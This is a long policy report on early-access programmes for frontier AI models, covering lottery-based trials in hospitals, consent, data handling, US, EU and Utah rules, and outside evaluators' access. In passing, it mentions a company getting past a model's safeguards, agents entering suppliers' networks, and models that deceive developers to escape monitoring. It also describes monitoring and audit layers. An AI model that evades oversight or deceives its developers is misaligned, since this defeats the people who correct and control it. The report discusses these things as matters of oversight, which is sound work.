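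When waiting would be dangerous for everyone, the developer shouldn't randomise access. It can still monitor what happens, or randomise something less important, such as how the model presents its patches.

### Is accepting the terms of service enough?

A customer who accepts terms of service agrees to the rules for using a product. Researchers should go further with participants by explaining what the study is for and what could go wrong, and by letting them withdraw without penalty.

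Facebook blurred this difference in an experiment it ran with scientists at Cornell. For a week in January 2012, the company showed nearly 700,000 users fewer positive or fewer negative posts from their friends, to see whether moods spread online. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive words themselves, though the effect was tiny. The paper, published in 2014, treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. After a public outcry, the journal published a statement of concern that users may not have had a proper chance to consent or opt out.

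Users may have objected to how Facebook changed their feeds, so it may not be enough for its defenders to reply that it changed feeds all the time without asking. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) argue in *Experimentation Aversion* that the famous corporate experiments caused outrage because they included policies that were objectionable on their own. Deliberately making someone's feed gloomier seems to fit that description.

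This suggests that developers should ask whether they would be willing to give either version to everyone and say so openly. Comparing two layouts for a list of security flaws would pass this test, but secretly switching off a safeguard for a random half of users would not.

Informed consent should be easier to get in early access than on a social network. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* says that platforms don't ask users for consent to tests run on them, and that users rarely know about the tests. For sensitive studies, it recommends asking for consent on a site the researchers control, or explaining the study afterwards if telling participants in advance would spoil it. An early-access developer already knows its participants and signs contracts with them, so it can ask for their consent before randomising access.

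A hospital that fears an attack may agree to anything to get the tool, so its signature is weaker evidence that it consented freely. The developer can reasonably insist on monitoring for misuse, because other people's safety depends on it, but it should make interviews and surveys optional.

The lottery is harder to make optional, because a hospital that could get the model without it would have little reason to enter. Hospitals that refuse are no worse off than if the programme had never existed, and the emergency route protects those that can't wait. Requiring the lottery is therefore acceptable, though it still puts some pressure on hospitals to agree.

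### What can employees refuse?

When a hospital enrols its software team, a programmer can't fully opt out, because even one who never opens the model will have to review code that colleagues wrote with it. But programmers can refuse interviews and refuse to let researchers analyse their individual records. Where the work allows, they should also be able to refuse to use the model. These rights are worth little if a manager can see who used them, so the researchers should handle refusals and give the employer only team totals.

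The logs measure the worker as well as the tool. Penda's ranking of clinicians against their peers may have helped patients, but a clinician near the bottom could reasonably have worried about their job. An employer should say in advance whether it will use study data to decide pay or dismissals, and the safest choice is not to use it for either.

### What do developers owe to people who never agreed?

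The study could also affect Penda's patients, just as a hospital's AI agent could affect suppliers whose systems it enters. Strangers can't consent to a risk they don't know about, so the developer needs substitutes for consent. It can set a low limit on the risk they bear and ask people with no stake in the product to review the plan. Penda got this kind of review, and approval, from an ethics committee and Kenya's health authorities, even though it called its rollout "quality improvement". *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* says that label may fit small changes to usual care better than "research" does.

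Any new software puts strangers at risk whether or not anyone studies it, so a study is no worse than an ordinary release in this respect. But a developer that keeps logs may discover harm that the victims haven't noticed, as Anthropic did when it reviewed its test runs. The developer then owes the victims a prompt warning and help with repairs, and any promise of confidentiality to partners should have an exception for this.

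### Why do people accept a policy but object to testing it?

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people. In the first study, participants read about a hospital director who wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist. In one version, the director printed the checklist on every doctor's badge, and in another, the director hung it up as a poster. In a third, the director ran an experiment that randomly assigned patients to one or the other. On a five-point scale of appropriateness, participants rated the badge 3.9, the poster 4.4 and the experiment 2.7.

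The results were similar for most of the other topics tested, and health professionals reacted in much the same way as the public. In one scenario, patients at a walk-in clinic already got whichever of two drugs the doctor on duty preferred, but people still objected more to a formal comparison of the drugs.

The reasons people gave were inconsistent. About 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the patients. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy for everyone made that complaint, although the stories they read didn't mention consent either. Others disliked the idea of treating people like "guinea pigs", or assumed that experts already knew which option was better.

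Dietvorst and colleagues thought the effect might come from how Meyer and colleagues compared the ratings. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, a dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each unacceptable to 30%, but a lottery between them is unacceptable to 60%. In the same way, an experiment can be rated worse than either of its options even if nobody dislikes experiments. A fairer test compares the experiment with the option each person likes least. When Dietvorst and colleagues estimated this for seven of the scenarios, the experiment scored 3.48 and the least-liked option 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. But each person in the original data had rated only one option, so the researchers had to pair up answers from different people to make this estimate.

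Heck, Chabris and colleagues then asked 1,955 people to rate all three options (*Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, 2020). In four of five scenarios, the experiment scored lower on average than people's own least-liked policy. The exception was the design of self-driving cars. Opinion was divided, with 44% ranking the experiment worst and 37% ranking it best.

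Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis challenged the finding again in 2023. They ran seven studies in several countries and found general aversion only in the one that copied the original exactly, according to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the other six changed many things at once, so nobody could tell which change mattered. They also pointed out that some measures did show aversion.

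Part of the disagreement may reflect a difference between what people say and what they do. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans about two ways to encourage poor households to replace old refrigerators. Only 39% called an experiment the most moral option. But when another group knew their choice might decide what happened to 200 real households, 72% chose the experiment. So did 67% of 75 officials and welfare workers. These people were choosing for others, the stakes were low, and some stood to earn money from the results, so the people who run hospitals may see a lottery for their own protection differently.

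The evidence suggests that many people dislike some experiments for reasons beyond the options being compared, but that their reactions depend heavily on the wording and the setting. The subject probably matters too. In *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed clinicians and the public during the pandemic and found the least aversion to trials of new COVID-19 drugs and vaccines. Few people thought doctors already knew what those trials would find. People may be similarly open to trials of a new AI model, although none of these studies tested early access to one.

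A developer that keeps the lottery quiet to avoid complaints would repeat Facebook's mistake. A summary of a talk by Meyer, on the website Rethinking Clinical Trials, suggests admitting that nobody knows which option is better and asking people to help find out. This may put some people off. In *Study design factors influencing patients' willingness to participate in clinical research*, patients were less willing to join a study when its description expressed equipoise (uncertainty about which treatment is better). But people who join only because they weren't told about the uncertainty haven't really consented.

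### Is an untracked release an experiment too?

Meyer and colleagues also argue that what people get outside an experiment is often just one arm of a comparison that nobody ran. For example, the education company Pearson gave schools different versions of its teaching software and was criticised when this became public. Two versions showed students encouraging messages, but students using the third, which had none, attempted more problems. If Pearson had added the messages for everyone, it probably would have avoided complaints, but no one would have found out that the messages didn't help.

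By this argument, an untracked early release exposes people to the same unknown effects as a trial does, but we learn much less from it. In slides for a 2019 talk, Meyer went further and said that organisations such as businesses and health systems often have an ethical duty to experiment, to find out what effects their own policies have.

This is a good reply to someone who accepts an open-ended release but rejects a lottery because the effects are unknown. It doesn't justify collecting more data about users. Even if the release is called an experiment, a hospital that takes a risk on a new model for its own benefit hasn't agreed to let researchers read its programmers' sessions. Researchers, unlike ordinary suppliers, may also want to keep a participant in a group that is doing worse until the result is clear, which is one reason research participants need extra protection.

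A comparison can need little data. To measure repair times, the developer needs only the dates when each flaw became public and when the hospital fixed it. Monitoring for misuse is far more intrusive, because someone has to examine what users typed, which may include source code, passwords or patients' details. Anthropic's cyber programme already involves such monitoring, although it does not assign access by lottery. The developer should justify each kind of record separately, delete it when it is no longer needed, and reuse misuse logs for research only with permission.

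Researchers can often work with aggregate figures. In *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability*, an experiment with vaccination adverts in six countries, Meta gave the researchers only aggregate figures, so their ethics board let them proceed without individual consent. Aggregate figures protect people less in a small team. If five programmers average ten hours a week with the model, and the four who remain after Ana leaves average nine in the same records, then Ana used it for 50 − 36 = 14 hours a week.

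A database of unrepaired flaws at 120 hospitals would be very useful to an attacker, so hospitals should keep the technical details to themselves and send only dates and severity ratings. Attackers could use even a list of the waiting group to find hospitals that lack the new tool.

But confidentiality can go too far. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with practitioners, and three were not expected to be published because of security or commercial concerns. If a developer asks hospitals to wait so that it can run a study, it should publish at least the overall result, even when the model did badly.

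### Who should get the scarce places?

Selecting applicants by need has the most obvious moral appeal, but need can mean how many people an organisation protects or how much the model would help it. A national electricity company protects more people than a rural clinic, but the clinic may have no security staff and so gain more from the model. Anthropic leaned towards the first meaning when it expanded Glasswing. Judging need also takes time, and applicants have a reason to exaggerate it.

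Expertise is a good reason for priority if experts will use the model safely or produce something that helps everyone. *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 post, argues on these grounds that outside safety researchers and auditors should have models as good as those available inside the AI companies. But choosing experts favours organisations that are already ahead. One commenter noted that groups with special access might keep quiet about it, partly to avoid attracting hackers and partly because others would complain that it was unfair. Others objected that this secrecy would stop evaluators from raising problems with their access. Secrecy could also spoil a trial if some of the control group already had the model.

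Commercial value is the weakest of the four grounds. Large customers may pay for the computing power a programme needs, but being able to pay doesn't give them a stronger claim to protection. A developer that reserves places for them should say so, and shouldn't claim that those places go to the organisations in greatest need.

A lottery is fair between applicants with roughly equal claims, and it prevents the developer from favouring its friends. It is unfair if it ignores large differences in need, but the developer can avoid this by giving needier applicants better odds. Suppose that 30 of the 120 hospitals have hardly any security staff. If each of them has a 70% chance of a place and each of the other 90 has a 43% chance, about 21 of the first group and 39 of the second get in, which fills the 60 places. Researchers can still compare winners with losers within each group and combine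 the results.

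## What do laws and government programmes require?

In 2026, the US government began to help decide who could use frontier models before their general release. Its published documents don't require early users to record anything or developers to find out how a model affected those users. The European Union (EU) has detailed rules for trying AI systems on real people, but they are poorly suited to general-purpose models. Utah has gone further than either, but only in one narrow area of medicine.

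### The June order and its unpublished framework

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, with the help of classified tests of their hacking skills. Under the framework, a developer can give the government a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

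Government testers can use the 30 days before early access begins to find out whether a model can break into a network, but they can't learn anything about early users in that time. The order has no clause on what trusted partners should record once they have the model, and it expressly does not create a mandatory licence.

Another part of the order could still produce useful data. It directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and help get them patched. If the clearinghouse kept dated records from organisations with and without access to a restricted model, researchers could compare how quickly each group repaired the same flaws. The order also directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where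 appropriate. A developer would learn more about ordinary users from these organisations' results than from Apple's.

The agencies met their deadline of 1 August. But *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished, so it may contain a data requirement that outsiders don't know about. If it does, the secrecy makes the data less useful, because hospitals hoping for access can't start keeping the right records in advance.

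### Who gets onto the trusted-partner list?

In July, CNBC cited two unnamed sources as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partners in Glasswing and Daybreak, but the White House called participation voluntary (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggests that by September companies were eager to join the trusted-partner programme but unsure how it worked.

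It is debatable how voluntary any of this is. OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 Sol before the government asked for a limited preview. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, notes that the broad launch came only after the administration gave a "green light", and argues that this made government approval of public releases a formal practice.

The government had already restricted Anthropic's models without a licensing law. In June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Combs reported. Anthropic found the rule too complex to enforce and shut down both models for nearly three weeks. According to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), the government acted after another company found a way round Fable's safeguards and alerted officials, not after a systematic evaluation. This episode gives developers good reason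 to agree to voluntary requests.

A lottery can still decide which hospitals get early access when government approval is required. Officials could approve all 120 hospitals in the invented protocol before the draw, which is also when the developer checks their security. But if officials use undisclosed criteria to choose which hospitals get access, they may pick the best-defended ones, and researchers can't adjust for criteria they don't know.

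### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an outside auditor to check it again, and appoints an independent board committee to oversee both. The accord imposes no penalties and sets no detailed standard for what the auditors must test, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*.

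CNA (2026) reported that the companies and the administration agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal teams and hire the auditors. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their controls, and "will aim" to have the board committees meet to review compliance.

The accord doesn't require data from early users either. Its monitoring covers deployment, so it might detect an agent that enters a supplier's network during an early-access programme. But an auditor could confirm that every control works without learning whether hospitals repair flaws faster with the model. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and could use those meetings to adopt a common definition of an adverse event. Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

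### Congress had three bills in December 2026

In early December, federal policy on early access still depended on executive orders and promises. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would give the government power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, although most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards and would rely on private verifiers.

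As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three would require developers to measure what early users do with a model. SAFE's evaluators would test models before anyone outside the company used them, so evidence from users would arrive after the first tests. According to a summary by Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the July version of FRONTIER, since revised, would have required developers to report on each model's capabilities and risks before or at deployment. It would also have required them to report critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

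Anthropic has privately offered lawmakers its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department would need a federal judge's order to halt a model, and could seek one only for an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A trial showing that a model doubled hospital outages would probably not meet that threshold, so the developer would still need its own stopping rule.

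### Does a limited release count as deployment?

Under California's SB 53, early access to a frontier model counts as deployment in most cases. The law requires the developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, with no minimum number of users. The definition excludes access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

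Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to search their own code, so the programme almost certainly counts as deployment. OpenAI's call for safety researchers probably doesn't, because the researchers were invited to evaluate the models. A trial in 120 hospitals is harder to classify, because the developer wants to evaluate the model and the hospitals want to repair their software.

If the exception covered such a trial, it would perversely excuse a developer that ran a careful study from publishing a transparency report, while still requiring one from a developer that handed out accounts and recorded nothing. A developer can avoid the question of whether the exception applies by publishing the report anyway.

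New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also counts making a model available to third parties as deployment, with an exception for evaluation. Neither New York nor California requires a comparison group or a record of ordinary results. California's report is due by the time the first hospital gets access, so the report can't include anything learned from that hospital.

Both states also require developers to report critical safety incidents, but generally only if someone has been hurt or property has been lost. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, drops the condition that harm must occur. Developers could then have to report some near misses, which a small programme is much more likely to see than a disaster. However, the draft leaves out incidents in which a model deceives its developer to escape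 controls or monitoring, which both states include.

### When do US research rules reach a private company?

The main federal rules on research with human subjects, known as the Common Rule, apply to studies that a federal agency conducts or funds. They usually require approval by an ethics board and informed consent. They generally don't cover studies that a company pays for itself. For example, the journal that published Facebook's mood experiment acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

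If a federal grant funded the hospital trial, the trial would have to follow the federal standards for research on people. A hospital's Medicare income wouldn't trigger this requirement, because it pays for treatment, not the study. A university partner may also apply the same standards to all its research, whoever funds it. Maryland requires all research on people in the state to follow them.

The Food and Drug Administration has separate rules for clinical studies of the products it regulates, including privately funded ones. These rules would cover a trial of AI software that counts as a medical device, such as a tool that diagnoses patients from scans, but not a trial of a model that repairs a hospital's booking system.

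The Common Rule covers a federally funded project only if it is research on people. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. A developer that tests a product only to decide whether to launch it might fall outside that definition, while one that plans to publish general findings probably falls inside it. The research must also involve information about people, such as a programmer's interview answers about their own work. The date on which a hospital fixed a flaw is a fact about the hospital, so it doesn't meet this requirement.

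These rules govern how a company treats participants but do not require it to run a study. A developer can avoid them by paying for a study with its own money and keeping the results private. This is legal in most states, but participants lose the outside review they would most want.

### Sandboxes and real-world tests in the EU

The EU's AI Act lets developers test a system before it goes on sale, either in a regulatory sandbox or in real-world conditions outside one. A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which an authority supervises a product's development and testing for a limited time.

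| | Sandbox (Articles 57 to 59) | Real-world test outside a sandbox (Articles 60 and 61) |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems | New AI systems that the authority admits, whether or not they are high-risk | High-risk systems on the Act's list of uses, such as those for hiring or credit scoring |
| Permission | The developer and the authority agree a plan | The authority approves a plan. Silence for 30 days counts as approval, unless national law requires an explicit decision |
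| Time limit | Depends on the project, and can be extended | Six months, with a possible extension of six more |
| Consent | The authority and the developer agree safeguards for any test on real people | Participants give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without a reason. There is a narrow exception for law enforcement |
| Reversal | Part of the agreed safeguards | It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions |
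| Results | The authority writes an exit report | The developer reports serious incidents and the final outcome |

The second route is close to what this report calls monitored access. The developer's plan must describe the test's aims, methods, participants and monitoring. The Act doesn't require a control group, so a developer can comply without learning what effect its system had.

The reversal condition suits a hiring tool, because an employer can reconsider a rejected applicant, but not a hacking model, because the damage from a break-in often can't be undone.

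In July 2026, an amending law known as the Omnibus postponed most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The duties for the listed uses moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, a company with a new hiring tool therefore has less reason to choose a supervised test, because it can sell the tool without meeting the high-risk duties. The Omnibus also gave member states more time to open their sandboxes.

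Both routes were written for AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from the general-purpose models they may be built with. The developer of a hospital cybersecurity tool built on Mythos Preview could apply for a sandbox. The tool probably wouldn't qualify for the second route, which is for high-risk systems. Even if the hospital counted as critical infrastructure, the Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from the safety components that count as high-risk.

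The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models are more likely to apply. Supplying a model for use in the EU as part of a business can count as placing it on the market, even if the model is free. Developers of the most powerful models then have to evaluate them, and document and report serious incidents. A developer making a limited release in Europe may therefore have to record serious incidents, but not find out whether ordinary users benefit.

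### Utah's staged prescription renewals

Utah allows companies to try AI services under agreements that relax particular state rules. In January 2026, it announced an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The agreement lasts a year and covers about 190 common drugs, but excludes riskier ones, such as those for pain and attention deficit disorders.

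For each class of drug, doctors review the first 250 renewals before the system can issue any on its own. After that, they check renewals once the system has issued them, and later check only a sample. Evidence from each step informs the next, much as Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend for new technologies in general.

If doctors find no dangerous mistake in the first stage's 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three (3 ÷ 250). A system that made such a mistake once in 500 renewals would have about a 61% chance of getting through the first stage without one. The later checks therefore matter at least as much as the first, and they must continue long enough to catch rarer mistakes.

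Utah's stages also measure safety better than benefit. A doctor can judge whether a renewal was appropriate, but not whether the patient would otherwise have run out of medicine. To learn that, Utah would need to compare users with similar patients who lack the system, perhaps by opening the service to randomly chosen clinics first. Even so, the agreement links wider use to data from early users, which no published federal measure on frontier models does.

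### Would mandatory vetting produce better evidence?

Sexton, writing for the think tank Third Way, argues that the United States should require an independent evaluation before any frontier model reaches the public, as it does for medicines. He proposes giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first, continuing to evaluate models after release, and making decisions temporary and reversible where possible. He also wants to raise the annual budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, from $15 million to at least $100 million.

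A data requirement would fit this plan well. The defenders' early access could supply evidence for the next decision, and the regulator could review it when the temporary decision expires. But Sexton doesn't ask for a comparison group, so the regulator would face the same problem as anyone reading Glasswing's totals.

The most serious objection is delay. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites propranolol, a heart drug that US regulators approved three years after it became available in Europe. They took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure. Officials get the blame when a drug does harm, but rarely when people die waiting for one. The essay adds that newer AI models often replace existing ones after only 10 to 15 months.

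This is a strong argument against making every release wait for a full trial. Waiting 20 weeks for the hypothetical hospital trial and its analysis would take up 31% to 46% of such a model's life. The argument is much weaker when a developer is already restricting a model, because a rule could require data during that period without extending it. Out of Control itself accepts early access for cybersecurity defenders.

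The essay also argues that an approval process for tools that generate speech may be an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a government ban on expression before it happens. Combs reported a related worry about the GPT-5.6 preview from John Coleman of the free-speech group FIRE, who feared that a few people would control a powerful expressive technology without democratic transparency. A duty to count outages and repair times restrains speech far less than a power to block a model. A duty to give users' prompts to the government would be much harder to defend, because people may avoid controversial subjects if officials can read their questions.

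The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to vetting because regulators can favour established companies or punish those they dislike. But it considers the White House's informal process worse than formal licensing. A licensing law would at least require public reasons and a chance to appeal, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get its models back. Cato wants Congress to pass a law with clear limits.

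By that reasoning, a data rule should fix in advance what developers have to measure and when the duty ends. Otherwise an official who dislikes a company could keep asking for more studies. Pre-registration would help because it would bind the regulator as well as the developer. If both had agreed that a rise in outages of less than 10% was acceptable, the regulator couldn't easily lower the limit to 5% after seeing the result.

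Critics also say that secret criteria help the biggest companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish its framework. Officials had previewed it to selected technology companies but largely left out smaller and open-source developers, who can't prepare for a review whose rules they haven't seen.

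Publishing the rules would fix that problem but would not make them cheaper to follow. The Active Site biology trial cost $1.9 million. That is 3.8% of annual revenue for a company earning $50 million, the threshold at which the draft Great American AI Act would start to apply, and about 0.02% for one earning $10 billion. If every developer had to run its own trial, the smaller company would spend a far larger share of its revenue. Lawmakers could reduce the burden by letting developers share trials, or by asking small programmes only for logs and incident reports.

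## Who should choose the participants and control the data?

A developer that runs its own early-access programme usually chooses the partners, holds the usage logs and decides what to publish. It also makes more money if the model looks good. This conflict of interest can distort the results even if every number the developer publishes is true.

Suppose a developer gives 60 of 120 hospitals a model that makes no difference to anything. It measures ten outcomes and finds these gaps between the two groups, where a plus sign means that hospitals with the model did better:

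+8%, +5%, +3%, +2%, +1%, −1%, −2%, −3%, −5%, −8%.

The ten results average zero, and chance would typically produce a spread like this if each had a standard error of about five percentage points. The developer announces that hospitals with its model repaired flaws 8% faster and had 5% fewer false alarms, but doesn't mention that they also had 8% more outages. An auditor who checked the two published figures against the logs would find no mistake, and would need the other eight results to notice the problem.

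Selective reporting can happen without anyone planning it. For example, a press officer may ask for highlights, and the staff who ran the programme may suggest the two results they find most interesting.

The choice of partners can mislead readers even if the trial is perfectly randomised. Suppose the model saves six days per repair at hospitals with a strong review team and none elsewhere, and a third of the applicants have such a team. A trial of all applicants would find an average saving of two days. If the developer admits only hospitals with strong teams, perhaps for good security reasons, the trial would find an average saving of six days.

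Whoever holds the logs also has to decide which outages the model caused. If it clearly caused seven and may have caused another five, the developer can honestly report seven and a sceptic 12. Pre-registration makes it harder to drop outcomes, but it doesn't settle doubtful cases or make an unusual group of participants representative.

### Four ways to run a study

| Who runs it | Speed | Access to data | Security | Independence |
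|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | Fastest, with no outside contract to negotiate | Has the usage logs, but has to ask partners for their results | No new people see secrets | None |
| The developer with an outside evaluator | Weeks to agree terms the first time | Whatever the contract allows | A few more people to vet | Partial, because the developer picks the evaluator and may pay it |
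| An independent research body | Slow to set up, faster once it has staff and participants | Can collect results directly from partners, but needs the developer for usage logs | Has to build its own secure storage | High, if its funding doesn't depend on the results |
| A government institute | Depends on its staff and budget | Can often see details that companies keep from other outsiders | Can handle classified material | Independent of the developer, but not of politicians |

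Companies have already trusted government institutes with sensitive material. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK and US institutes several versions of their safety filters and details of known weaknesses. But a government that also helps choose the trusted partners, as the US government now does, would be judging its own choices.

For a trial like the one in 120 hospitals, it makes sense to split the work between the developer and an independent research body. The developer can check each applicant's security, since it knows how someone could misuse the model. The research body can then draw the lots, collect the results and publish them. The hospitals know when they repaired each flaw, so they can send those dates directly to the research body. The developer then has to supply only the usage logs and never controls the data on the main outcome.

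A preview lasting a few weeks leaves no time to arrange outside evaluation. Anthropic announced the first outside team with employee-like access 33 days after promising such access, and OpenAI took 65 days to announce its first agreements. A developer that wants outside evaluation of a short preview therefore needs a contract in place before the model is ready.

Finding money that doesn't come from the developer is harder. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) who would pay evaluators. Developers could pay into a common fund that chooses the research body, or at least set the full fee before anyone sees a result.

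### Proposals for making access decisions more open

Four employees of Comcast, a US internet provider, argue in a paper published by Aspen Digital that individual companies shouldn't decide by themselves who gets early access to models with strong hacking skills. They want a public process, which they call Responsible Advanced Access, to answer five questions:

- Who is eligible?
- What must participants do in return?
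- In what order do organisations get access, and how fast does the programme grow?
- Who coordinates it?
- What are the rules, and what happens to those who break them?

They base their approach on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which people report a software flaw privately and give those responsible time to fix it before details become public. They worry that a company choosing participants alone will miss whole sectors, because no company knows what software every power grid or phone network runs. Comcast might benefit from a wider list of participants, but the point holds for any industry the developer doesn't know well.

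The Comcast proposal would make the eligibility criteria and the application process public. Participants would have to test in a structured way and share lessons promptly. The proposal doesn't require them to record a common outcome, so two hospitals could follow all the rules and still report results that can't be compared.

In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) come closer to asking for outcome data. They want each developer to write a Responsible Access Policy with a matrix of user groups and kinds of access. For example, a government institute might get the model's weights, trusted researchers might be allowed to train the model further, and the public might only chat with it. The developer would assess the risks and benefits of each combination and commit in advance to the conditions for granting or withdrawing access.

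If the evidence on a group is unclear, Kembery and Reed suggest letting it use the model for a sustained period through a closely monitored API. This is effectively monitored access, though they present it as an option and don't mention a control group. The developer would publish a summary of its policy and a short document on each release decision. A longer report would contain the full evaluation and the circumstances that would change the decision, but Kembery and Reed don't say that it would be public. Outsiders most need to see those circumstances, because without them they can't tell whether the developer kept its commitment.

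*Proposal: The Glasswing Standard*, an online forum post, proposes publishing the opinions of the early users themselves. AI companies and the government would agree on a standard group of organisations that gets each new model first, and each member would regularly report whether it thinks the model is safe yet. The reports would be advisory at first, but a later version of the standard might require a large majority to approve a release.

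Under the post's proposal, these reports are meant to show which organisations have good judgement, but that could take a long time. If one release in 20 does serious harm, an organisation that calls every model safe will be right 95% of the time. Each member also decides what "safe" means, so two members could disagree without either being wrong. Testing their judgement would require predictions of something measurable, such as the number of serious outages in the first three months, but the proposal doesn't require members to report any such outcome.

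One commenter objected that vetting would concentrate power in organisations that already have it. The post's author replied that exclusive access would last only two or three months, and that membership could rotate. The commenter answered that a few months is a large part of a model's life, and that membership would rotate among similar organisations. A lottery among qualified applicants would be fairer, but it wouldn't help anyone who fails the vetting. Members might also have a commercial reason to call a model unsafe, because that would prolong their head start over competitors.

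Charnock and colleagues deal with a different group, outside experts who test a model for dangerous capabilities. They define three levels of access:

- **Level 1:** evaluators can question the model, including versions without safety training, and get basic information about it for at least 20 working days.
- **Level 2:** they can also train it further on their own data, see how likely it was to choose each word, and read detailed descriptions of the developer's tests.
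- **Level 3:** they can examine and change the model's internal workings and read the developer's full test reports, with more than 20 working days to do so.

The levels are meant to define "appropriate" access, which the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for but doesn't specify. They would not by themselves make results public, and they don't cover what happens to early users. But if a published evaluation stated its access level, readers would know how much the evaluators could have missed.

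A study of early users could use the same idea. At the first level, outsiders would see only the developer's totals. At the second, they would see each hospital's results without its name, and at the third, the original logs. In the example with ten outcomes, an evaluator could have found the missing outages from every hospital's results, but not from the published totals alone.

### What have developers promised evaluators, and what have they done?

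On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman soon made the same promise for OpenAI. Outside evaluators had often tested only the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the problems that arose much earlier in development and led to the Hugging Face breach.

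Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

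Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator showed how hard it can be to keep evaluators independent. It picked Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic and that Anthropic would pay directly. A group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing such ties, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

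Anthropic announced a stronger arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company hardware, and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. Newer evaluators get less favourable terms. For example, SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews biological risks, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

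OpenAI announced agreements with its four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models work against their developers' intentions. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests. METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results), and Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

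Critics say this falls well short of employee-like access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts them, the assessors must involve the company before having any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

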